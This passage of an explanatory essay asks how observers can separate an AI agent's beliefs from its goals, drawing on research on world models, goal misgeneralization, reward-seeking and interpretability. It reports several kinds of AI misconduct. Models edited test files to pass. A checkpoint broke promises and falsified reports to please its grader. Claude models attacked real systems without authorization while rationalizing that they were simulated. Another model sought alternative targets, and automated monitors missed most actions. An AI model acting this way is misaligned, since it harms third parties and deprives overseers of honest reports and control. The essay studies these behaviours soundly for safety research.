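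*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar planner that computes the joint probability of a goal and a belief, using a language model to estimate how likely each action is. In practice, the planner selects the explanation with the highest accumulated likelihood. Those likelihoods should be equal for the depot-seeker and the charger-seeker, so small errors in the language model's estimates would determine which explanation the planner selects.

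Other researchers still write the models by hand. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) presents memo, a programming language for modeling agents who reason about each other. A few lines can express that Zoe meets Ali at a bar and concludes that he probably works nearby. As in the noodle shop example, the programmer decides which beliefs and goals are possible.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to the noodle shop example, but it reverses the premise. It simulates pedestrians who walk to 24 places that are all open, though some pedestrians wrongly believe that certain places are closed. A neural network learns to infer each pedestrian's desires from ten earlier walks, and their beliefs from those walks and five recent ones. If someone used to visit a cafe often and has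 stopped, the network can treat this as evidence that they think it has closed.

A pedestrian might also have stopped liking the coffee. The simulation excludes this because it fixes every pedestrian's tastes, and the network trains on the pedestrians' actual beliefs and desires, which the simulator supplies. Doering and colleagues say they don't claim that behavior alone would identify these beliefs and desires.

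Even with this help, the network had trouble finding false beliefs. It classified 76 percent of beliefs correctly, but most of those were true beliefs that a place was open. On false beliefs, its F1 score, which combines the share it found with the share of its reports that were right, was only 33 percent. Yet a version with no beliefs in its model predicted people's destinations about as well, to within one percentage point, so predicting accurately where an agent will go is poor evidence that an observer has understood what the agent believes.

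## What an agent's competence shows about its beliefs

Kosoy's formula uses an agent's success to choose between possible goals. If the observer already knows the goal, success can instead be evidence about the agent's beliefs. A robot that repeatedly reaches whatever place its operators name is very unlikely to be wrong about where those places are.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. They present it as the missing member of a set of three problems, each of which takes two things as known and works out the third:

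| Problem | Known | Worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Goal and world model | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and world model | Goal |
| Recovering a world model | Policy and goal | World model |

### Bets that reveal a belief

The agent in the theorem is *goal-conditioned*, meaning it receives a goal as input and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the charger, then return to the gate", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

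The agent may be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance, where $\delta$ is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would succeed 90 percent of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.2$ must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

Suppose also that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. Let $p$ be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some outcome. Then the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat p$ with

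$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an observer extracts $\hat p$ by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a warehouse has a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. The observer asks a robot to flash either a blue or a red light and then push the door ten times. If the robot flashes blue, it achieves the goal when the door opens at most $k$ times. If it flashes red, it achieves the goal when the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence whether a push opens the door, so its choice of color is effectively a bet on whether the door will open more than $k$ times.

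The observer repeats the question for each $k$ from 0 to 10 and notes only the light. A robot that knows the true probability bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is 2, because three or more openings happen 62 percent of the time. It switches to "at most $k$" when $k$ is 3, because three or fewer happen 65 percent of the time. From this switch, the observer estimates the probability as 3/10.

Each push counts as two subgoals and the light as one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. For a robot that never does worse than the best possible agent, the bound is

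$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.3\times0.7}{20}}\approx0.145$$

With a hundred pushes, the depth is 201 and the flawless robot's bound falls to about 0.046. At that depth, a robot with a failure rate of 0.9 has a bound of 0.145, the same as the flawless robot's at depth 21. Success at long tasks is therefore strong evidence of accurate beliefs, even if the agent succeeds much less often than it could.

Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the door opens on 60 percent of pushes. It will switch bets at 6 instead of 3. When $k$ is 5, it bets on more than five openings and wins about 5 percent of the time, while the other bet would have won 95 percent of the time. Once the goal is fixed, we can detect a large false belief about the door from the robot's failures.

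Richens and colleagues' estimates have to match the real environment. Savage's theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent's beliefs do, because it can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.

### One-step goals and the experiments

The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at every goal concerning what happens immediately after its next action, its policy gives no bound on any transition probability. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from the agent's choices. At most, one-step choices show which of two actions is more likely to achieve a goal, but not how likely either is to achieve it.

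Richens and colleagues ran their experiments in a single randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then queried them using a simplified version of the procedure. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth | Agents with 500 steps of experience | Agents with 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
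| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Agents at every level of experience failed completely at some goals. This violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still fairly accurate on average. Nayebi (2026) later proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a low average failure rate is enough.

However, these agents planned with explicit world models. The experiments show that an observer can recover a model that is already there. They don't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one, so the support for that claim comes from the theorem.

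The agents' explicit models also explain why the error for the inexperienced agents hardly changes between depth 50 and depth 600. Deeper goals measure an agent's own model more precisely, but after only 500 steps that model was wrong, so most of the remaining error comes from the agent's model.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant better suited to finding false beliefs. The observer assumes that the agent *would* succeed if its world model were true, rather than that it succeeds in the real environment. The observer can then use the same questions to recover the agent's model, accurate or not. A robot that switches at 6 believes that the door opens about 60 percent of the time. But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it, which is part of what the original theorem is meant to prove.

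*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a coin always wins at least half as often as it could, but its choices reveal nothing about the door.

Cifuentes also covers agents that can't see the full state of the environment. Such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If its goals concern only what it observes, it may not need to know the hidden state. A robot whose goal is to make a screen display "delivered" has to be right about the screen, but not necessarily about the parcel.

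### How far charity becomes a theorem

Davidson's principle of charity required an interpreter to assume that most of an agent's beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues infer the accuracy of an agent's beliefs from its measured success, so within the limits of their theorem an observer no longer has to assume it. The theorem also specifies which beliefs must be accurate and how accurate, which Davidson's argument did not.

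The main limit is that somebody must give the agent its goals, and the observer must know them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that earlier theorems of this kind all treat the agent as a function from a known task or environment to a policy. If the observer is wrong about the goal, a difference in values can again look like a difference in beliefs. For example, a robot might correctly believe that the door opens on 30 percent of pushes, but care 25 times as much about winning with the red light as with the blue one. With ten pushes, it would switch at 6, just like the robot that believes the probability is 60 percent.

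Longer goals would distinguish those two robots. With a hundred pushes, the robot with the odd values switches at 38 and the one with the false belief at 60. For the first robot to keep behaving like the second, its preference for red would have to grow enormously with the number of pushes. An observer who can rule that out has an advantage over one who sees only single choices, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the robot's values.

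An agent may also understand an instruction differently from the people who gave it. Suppose a robot's map swaps the charger and the depot, and the robot also takes the word "charger" to mean the depot. When its operators send it to the charger, it looks for the depot on its map, finds it marked where the charger actually is, and arrives at the charger. The two errors cancel every time, so an observer would wrongly conclude that the map is correct, when the robot's success depends on both the map and how it interprets the instruction.

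The observer must also measure success in the real environment, because success in a simulator shows only that the agent's beliefs about the simulator are accurate.

Even flawless performance is weak evidence of what an agent believes about rare events. Suppose that one push in a thousand topples a shelf. At depth 201, the error bound for a flawless robot is about 0.003, three times the actual probability. If the observer asks for bets on how many of a hundred pushes will topple the shelf, a robot that knows the risk gives the same answers as one that thinks it is zero. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

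An agent's failure doesn't show that its beliefs are false, because an agent with accurate beliefs may still plan badly. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses a model to plan or knows what is in it. If a belief requires an internal representation, the theorem shows what an agent's behavior takes into account, but not whether the agent believes it.

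### Accurate beliefs and unfamiliar situations

Bellot and colleagues call an AI *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the effects that actually occur there. Suppose an observer assumes that an AI is grounded in the environment it has experienced. Bellot and colleagues ask what the observer can predict about the AI's decision after something changes. The AI is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

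Their medical AI, which must choose between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed, is neither. In training, 40 percent of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment B worked for all of them, and treatment A worked for half. The AI therefore knows how this 40 percent will respond. The other 60 percent had a different blood pressure, and nothing in the data shows how the treatments would work for them once the drug has changed it. The AI may believe anything about that, so the extreme cases are as follows:

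| What the AI believes about the other 60 percent | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works for all of them, B for none | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B works for all of them, A for none | 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 | 0.8 |

The AI may therefore rate B as much as 0.4 below A, or A as much as 0.8 below B. Bellot and colleagues write these lower bounds as −0.4 and −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if one of the bounds is above zero. With the same success rates, that would happen if more than two-thirds of the training patients had already had the right blood pressure. The AI would then have to prefer B, whatever it believed about the rest.

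The bounds get worse as the observer assumes less:

| What the observer assumes | Lower bound on B minus A | Lower bound on A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and wants what the observer measures | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which is at least 90 percent likely to count a patient as healthy when the measured result does | −0.64 | −0.82 |
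| It knows that something has changed, but the observer doesn't know what it takes the change to be | −1 | −1 |

A bound of −1 means that past behavior provides no information about the choice. Grounding in several environments can tighten the bounds, because each environment rules out some of the world models that fit the others.

In the second row the AI's beliefs may be slightly false, and in the third its goal may be slightly wrong. Both possibilities widen the range of choices the observer has to allow for. If the AI unexpectedly chooses A for the new patients, the observer can't tell from that choice alone whether the AI had a mistaken belief about the drug or an unusual idea of health.

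### What the AI thinks about harm and fairness

Someone deciding whether to trust the medical AI might also ask whether it believes that it treats people fairly. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition, on which a decision is fair to a patient if the AI expects that the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose that 70 percent of the patients in one group recover. The AI's behavior is consistent with it believing that anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of them would have recovered if they had belonged to the other group, which is a difference of −70 to +30 percentage points. This range always includes zero, so we can never conclude from the AI's behavior that it considers its decision unfair. Nor can we conclude that it considers the decision even roughly fair, because the range always spans 100 percentage points.

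Behavior reveals somewhat more about an agent's beliefs about harm. They define a decision as harming a patient if the patient would have been better off under a default treatment. If the default cures 70 percent of patients and the AI's choice cures 50 percent, an AI that knows both figures must believe that its choice harms between 20 and 50 percent of patients. The exact figure depends on how many patients both treatments would cure.

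No success rate can settle that, because each patient receives only one treatment. Nayebi proves this more generally. An observer can recover every transition probability exactly from an agent that is perfect at all the either-or goals, but those probabilities don't determine what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

### A long record of deliveries

Suppose the warehouse robot has carried ten thousand parcels to the depot without a failure. If it wants to deliver parcels, it has done very well. But the charger-seeker with the swapped map would have the same record, as long as workers unload the parcels when it arrives. The operators would count every trip as a success, even though none of them achieved the robot's own goal.

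Even if the robot wants to deliver parcels, the record covers only one goal, repeated many times. A fixed list of turns would be enough to produce that record. To recover more of the robot's world model, the operators would have to send it to many places, in different orders and by different routes.

If the robot reached every place it was told to go, its testers could conclude that its map was correct, provided that it understood their words. They would not know where it would go if left alone. But they could treat its map as known and infer its goal from its free choices, much as Reddy and colleagues used known tasks to learn players' false beliefs before inferring their goals. If the robot then turned left at the fork without orders, it would probably want to reach the depot. This assumes that it was trying to follow orders during the tests, and that it uses the same map when it has no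 orders.

A record of varied successes still covers only the conditions under which the robot worked. Suppose that the freight elevator has always run when the corridor lights were on and stopped when they were off. One robot may believe that the elevator needs the lights, and another that a single switch controls both. Both beliefs fit every delivery equally well. If only the lights then fail, the first robot will take the ramp and the second the elevator, although both want to reach the depot.

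## Changing what an AI believes to find out what it wants

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

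The agent may have wanted to go right and never cared about coins, or it may have wanted the coin and been mistaken about where to find it. Langosco and colleagues favor the first explanation, but they also write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place, which sounds more like a mistake than a different goal.

In principle, an experimenter could find out whether the agent wants the coin or wants to go right by changing its belief about where the coin is while keeping its goal fixed. An agent that wants the coin will go wherever it now believes the coin is, while an agent that wants to go right will still go right. Estimating beliefs and goals together from observed choices requires a prior to choose between explanations that fit those choices equally well, but in this experiment the agent's behavior would distinguish them.

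### What the coin agent wanted

Moving the coin changes the world but not necessarily what the agent believes, so it is not quite this experiment. An agent that wanted the coin but couldn't recognize it in a new place would run past it, just like an agent that didn't want it.

Other evidence suggests that the agent had no opinion about the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) studied agents trained on the same game and found signs that their internal state did not represent the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, barely more than the 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Even that advantage might come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping up and down while the coin lay to its left.

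Langosco and colleagues also tested the agent on levels where it could pass through the end wall. If it had wanted the coin and believed the coin was beside the wall, it should have stopped there. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. This result still fits an agent that wants the coin and believes the coin is always farther to the right. The agent's network had no memory, so the agent could have kept that belief without ever noticing that it was wrong.

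The agent was trained with a second component, a *critic*, that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues describe this as the critic valuing the wrong thing. But the critic's output is a forecast, and a forecast of reward beside an empty wall is false, so one could equally call it a mistaken belief. Either way, the part of the agent that chose its moves didn't act on this forecast, since it ran past the spot where the forecast was highest.

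Their game of keys and chests is just as ambiguous. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It may have come to want keys, or it may have wanted to open chests and expected to find more chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display, which is hard to explain as a mistake about the number of chests.

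More varied training produces agents that go for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels made a large difference, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying its position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But retraining can't reveal what the original agent wanted, because rewarding the agent for reaching coins may change its goal as well as its beliefs.

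### What a change of belief can separate

An agent with goal $R$ and beliefs $B$ follows a policy $p(R,B)$. Two explanations of its behavior, $(R_1,B_1)$ and $(R_2,B_2)$, fit equally well when $p(R_1,B_1)=p(R_2,B_2)$. If an experimenter replaces the agent's beliefs with a known set $B^{*}$, the first explanation predicts $p(R_1,B^{*})$ and the second predicts $p(R_2,B^{*})$. The agent's behavior can then favor one explanation if these two policies differ and the experimenter has changed nothing else.

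Correcting the warehouse robot's map separates the depot-seeker from the charger-seeker. New evidence alone never separates Robots 1 and 2, so the experimenter would have to overwrite the odds they assign. An engineer can edit a robot's map, whereas Karni, Schmeidler and Vind could only ask people to imagine having different beliefs.

A language model has no map that an engineer can edit, so researchers use *synthetic document fine-tuning* to change its beliefs. They have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that treat some false claim as true, then train the model they are studying to predict their text. This training doesn't reward the model for acting on the claim.

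In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used such documents to teach a model 52 made-up facts about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these supposed flaws. It also began to exploit the other five, and new flaws described in news articles in its prompt. A model would have reason to do this if it wanted high scores, but not if it had only learned to like chocolate.

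### Why one changed belief is not enough

Marks and colleagues deliberately gave their model its goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research looked for a goal that a model might have picked up in ordinary training. They wanted to know whether a model tries to do what its users and developers intend or what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

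The researchers used synthetic documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe such a statement or might recognize it as a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, since the model might have copied the behavior.

Most of their experiments concern trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a compact "list comprehension" or a longer "for-loop". Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and starts writing them. It may want to please the grader, or it may want to please its users and assume that they like whatever the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues call this kind of inference *belief transfer*, and it spoiled their early experiments. For example, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the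 documents that EU law favored comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the documents might also just bring comprehensions to mind.

Their solution is to teach the model two opposed beliefs at once, and a second copy the reverse. The table shows what each kind of model should write.

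| What the model wants | It learns only that the grader likes comprehensions | It learns that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops | It learns that the grader likes loops and users like comprehensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To please the grader | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Loops |
| To please users | Comprehensions, if it assumes that users agree | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Neither | Its usual style | Its usual style | Its usual style |

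Let $G_f$ mean that the grader prefers a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, and $D_{\neg f}$ that another party prefers the opposite. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the other party.

### Checking the method on known goals

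To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version was trained to please. For instance, when the grader's preference conflicted with the users', the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points.

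The user-pleasing model did less well. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favored the grader over users, though it favored users more than the original gpt-oss-120b did. The original leaned toward the grader, and the training to please users had the weakest effect. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in what a model wants than at establishing what it wants most. Højmark and colleagues caution that their brief training probably gave these models shallow habits, which may be easier to detect than a deep goal.

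Two models from another AI safety group, Redwood Research, provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded them for passing automatic tests of their code, and they had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood's separate impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned to care about the grader in general, not just about this one way of cheating.

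### Broken promises

The main results come from *checkpoints*, saved copies of a model from different points in its training. OpenAI supplied four from a training run of its o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On questions of coding style, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

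Højmark and colleagues then studied honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

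| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A test that tempted the models to falsify reports produced the same pattern.

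Comparing the two copies suggests that the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. If we had seen only the copy that broke its promise 9 percent of the time, we might have thought that the model valued honesty.

The model may still have wanted to do what OpenAI intended. It might have reasoned that OpenAI built the grader, and that what a company rewards is better evidence of its wishes than what its leaders announce. The opposed beliefs make this explanation less natural but don't exclude it. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint knew what the leadership wanted and did something else. It recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then considered what the grader would mark as a pass, and broke its promise.

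### Whether only the belief changed

The experiment works only if the documents change what the model believes. The models could recite the claims when asked directly, but didn't always recall them during a task. A gap near zero could therefore mean that a model doesn't care about the grader, or that it didn't recall the claims. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the results became reliable, so a null result on an unfamiliar model would be hard to interpret. A large gap is more informative, because it could arise only if the model used the belief.

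Fine-tuning on either version of the documents also pushed the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. The 40 percent and 24 percent rates therefore don't measure how often the original checkpoint would break a promise. Only the difference between them is evidence about its goals, and only if the fine-tuning affected both copies equally in other respects.

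Finally, the method doesn't show why a model wants the grader's approval. It might want approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Changing another of the model's beliefs might distinguish these motives. If the model came to believe that the grader's scores no longer affected anything, it might keep pleasing the grader if it wanted approval for its own sake, but it would have no reason to if approval was only a means.

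### The dispute over the 2026 incidents

The same problem arose outside a planned experiment when Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three incidents, and staff later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. Several facts suggest that the models held a false belief: the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits, and two of the models repeatedly described what they found as a simulation.

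Anthropic now thinks that these statements came partly from the models' desire to finish the task. An innocent mistake should depend on the evidence, but Claude Mythos 5's statements about its situation also depended on other things. Researchers paused its transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it said they might in up to 88 percent of answers. Later the rate fell close to zero, even though signs that the systems were real kept accumulating. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm if the researchers told it that its operators wouldn't see the answer (27 percent against 13 percent). When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

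Replaying the transcripts with altered evidence tests the models' beliefs more directly. Strong hints that the systems were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. But telling it outright that a host was on the public internet made it abandon its original route.

Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In unmodified replays, it acted against the target about 69 percent of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business left the rate at about 67 percent. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 percent, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. We would expect this if the model cared about permission and wrongly thought it had it. The operator's note is weaker evidence than the banner, because a model might obey an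 order without caring about permission. But the mistake wasn't excusable, because Opus 4.7 questioned its authorization in only 1.5 percent of replays, and when researchers asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that nobody had.

An unreleased research model stopped on its own when it recognized the name of a real company. In replays from that point, it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time, and it never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. In another experiment, they gave it only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In every run, it left the real targets alone but then looked for other targets that might be simulated.

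That last result is hard to explain as either an innocent mistake or a desire to harm anyone. The model seems to have wanted to finish its task and looked for beliefs that would let it continue. Correcting such a model's belief helps only until it finds another convenient one. This kind of biased reasoning can also mislead an observer. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when given only the actions and their results.

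Anthropic also accuses the models of recklessness, which concerns how much weight they gave to possible harm. Suppose that continuing is worth $b$ to a model if its target is simulated and costs $h$ if the target is real, while stopping is worth nothing. If the model gives probability $p$ to the target being real, it should continue only when

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{b}{h}>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

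At one point Mythos 5 put $p$ at 5 percent and carried on. If that was its real estimate, it gave finishing the exercise at least one-nineteenth as much weight as avoiding harm to a real third party. The plain statement raised $p$ nearly to 1, and at that level almost any agent that gives harm some weight will stop. Giving harm too little weight could therefore explain why Mythos 5 ignored strong hints but responded to the plain statement.

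However, this estimate of its values depends on what it said about its beliefs. When the researchers challenged it, Mythos 5 called the 5 percent a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. At 1 percent, the same behavior implies only that finishing mattered one ninety-ninth as much as avoiding harm. By stating a more convenient belief, the model made its values look better without changing what it did. (It also said that its next step wouldn't itself cause harm, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

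The evidence therefore supports a different diagnosis for each model. Opus 4.7 acted on a false belief about permission that it should have checked, and the research model acted on a false belief that it had reasoned its way into. A false belief may also have contributed to Mythos 5's behavior, but strong hints did not change that behavior, so it is hard to avoid concluding that the model was reckless.

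### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic then recreated the exercises as simulations and tested newer models. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Attacking a simulated company harms nobody, so these runs don't show whether the models would attack a real one. They might stop once they had good evidence that the company was real, or they might explain the evidence away, as Mythos 5 had done.

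Suspicion can also make a model look better than it is. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. It sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. An observer who saw only the choice would have concluded that the model cared about users, when it was trying to please the grader.

Setting aside the runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions a test is an imperfect filter, because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does, and it may mention one without changing its behavior. Oversight that relies on reading a model's reasoning and actions may also be getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on its tests of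 models before their release.

The confound has the same structure as the swapped map. A model that values honesty and a model that values approval may both behave honestly when they think somebody is testing them. They differ only when they believe that nobody is checking, so a test they recognize won't reveal the difference. An experimenter could try to instill that belief with synthetic documents, and Højmark and colleagues suggest using their method this way to study other traits that suspicion would otherwise hide. They are unsure how long it will work. A more capable model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs, conclude that it was being tested, and hide the preferences the experiment was meant to reveal.

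## Whether a system's internal states settle what it wants

The impossibility results for inverse reinforcement learning assume that the observer knows an agent's policy but nothing about what produces it. Engineers who have trained a neural network can also read every weight and activation. A natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore to look for the system's beliefs in its internal states instead of inferring them from its behavior.

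An engineer can tell a robot's goal from its false beliefs by inspecting its internal states if somebody wrote its code by hand. The engineer opens the map file, finds two labels swapped, and reads the destination in another file. A trained network has no labeled files, so the engineer has to work out which patterns of activity serve as its map and which as its destination, and the network may not represent the two separately.

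### Logging an AI's thoughts

Chalmers calls this project *propositional interpretability*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the charger is on the left", and believing it and wanting it to be true are two attitudes a system might take toward it. Knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough to identify the proposition it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

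His main challenge to researchers is *thought logging*, which means building a second system that takes a full description of an AI's computations and lists its attitudes as they change. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, forms the goal of making that move, and makes it. Logs for the two warehouse robots might look like this:

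| Entry | Depot-seeker | Charger-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the depot | Reach the charger |
| Judgment | The depot is on the left | The charger is on the left |
| Action | Turn left | Turn left |

A complete log of a system's attitudes would be infinite, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the judgments that are active at the time, or only the attitudes that match a query. He would also like *reason logging*, which links each attitude to the ones that produced it. Such links would have helped in the dispute over the Claude incidents, where it mattered whether the model's belief that it was in a simulation led to its plan or the other way around.

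None of this requires an AI to have a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70. Chalmers calls such states generalized attitudes and sets aside the question of consciousness.

### Telling a stored belief from a stored goal

Philosophers have proposed two main ways to determine what an internal state represents. The first is based on *information*, meaning what the state correlates with. For example, a pattern that appears whenever a cat is in view probably represents cats. The second is based on *use*, meaning how the state affects later processing and behavior. Chalmers reports a growing view that a full theory needs both, because information works poorly for abstract concepts and a state's use is often consistent with several interpretations.

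Suppose engineers find a pattern of activity in the charger-seeker's network, and reversing it makes the robot turn right at the fork. They may have changed its belief about where the charger is, or they may have changed its destination from the charger to the depot, which it believes is on the right. Either change would produce the same turn, so the turn doesn't show whether the pattern represents a belief or a goal.

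They could also test the pattern by showing the robot that the charger is on the other side of the fork, or by moving the robot to a different building. A belief about this fork should change in the first test and have no effect in the second, while the goal of charging should persist in both. These tests can't always distinguish a goal from a belief, because some goals are only means to others. The robot's goal of turning left, for example, will disappear when it sees the charger on the right, just as a belief would.

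Inspecting their internal states could distinguish even Robots 1 and 2, which make the same choices on any evidence. If a robot stores its probabilities and values separately, an engineer can identify the probabilities because they are the numbers that a sensor reading changes. But a robot can choose equally well by storing only the products of the two, 0.8 for the left and 0.2 for the right, and multiplying those by the sensor's reliability. Training that rewards only good choices doesn't favor storing the two separately, and if a network stores only the products, an engineer won't find separate probabilities and values inside it.

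### What the tools have found

The best evidence so far concerns belief-like states. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained *probes*, small separate classifiers whose only input is the network's activity, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives the probes' error rate as 1.7 percent. A probe might succeed by recovering the moves and computing the board from them, so the researchers also edited the activity to represent a black tile as white. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board.

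Probes are harder to train for goals. Researchers can label the Othello examples because they know the true state of the board, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to label examples for goals without independent information about what a system wants. Models deliberately given a goal, like those in the grader experiments, could provide labeled examples. But a goal installed by brief training may look different inside a network from one the network picked up on its own.

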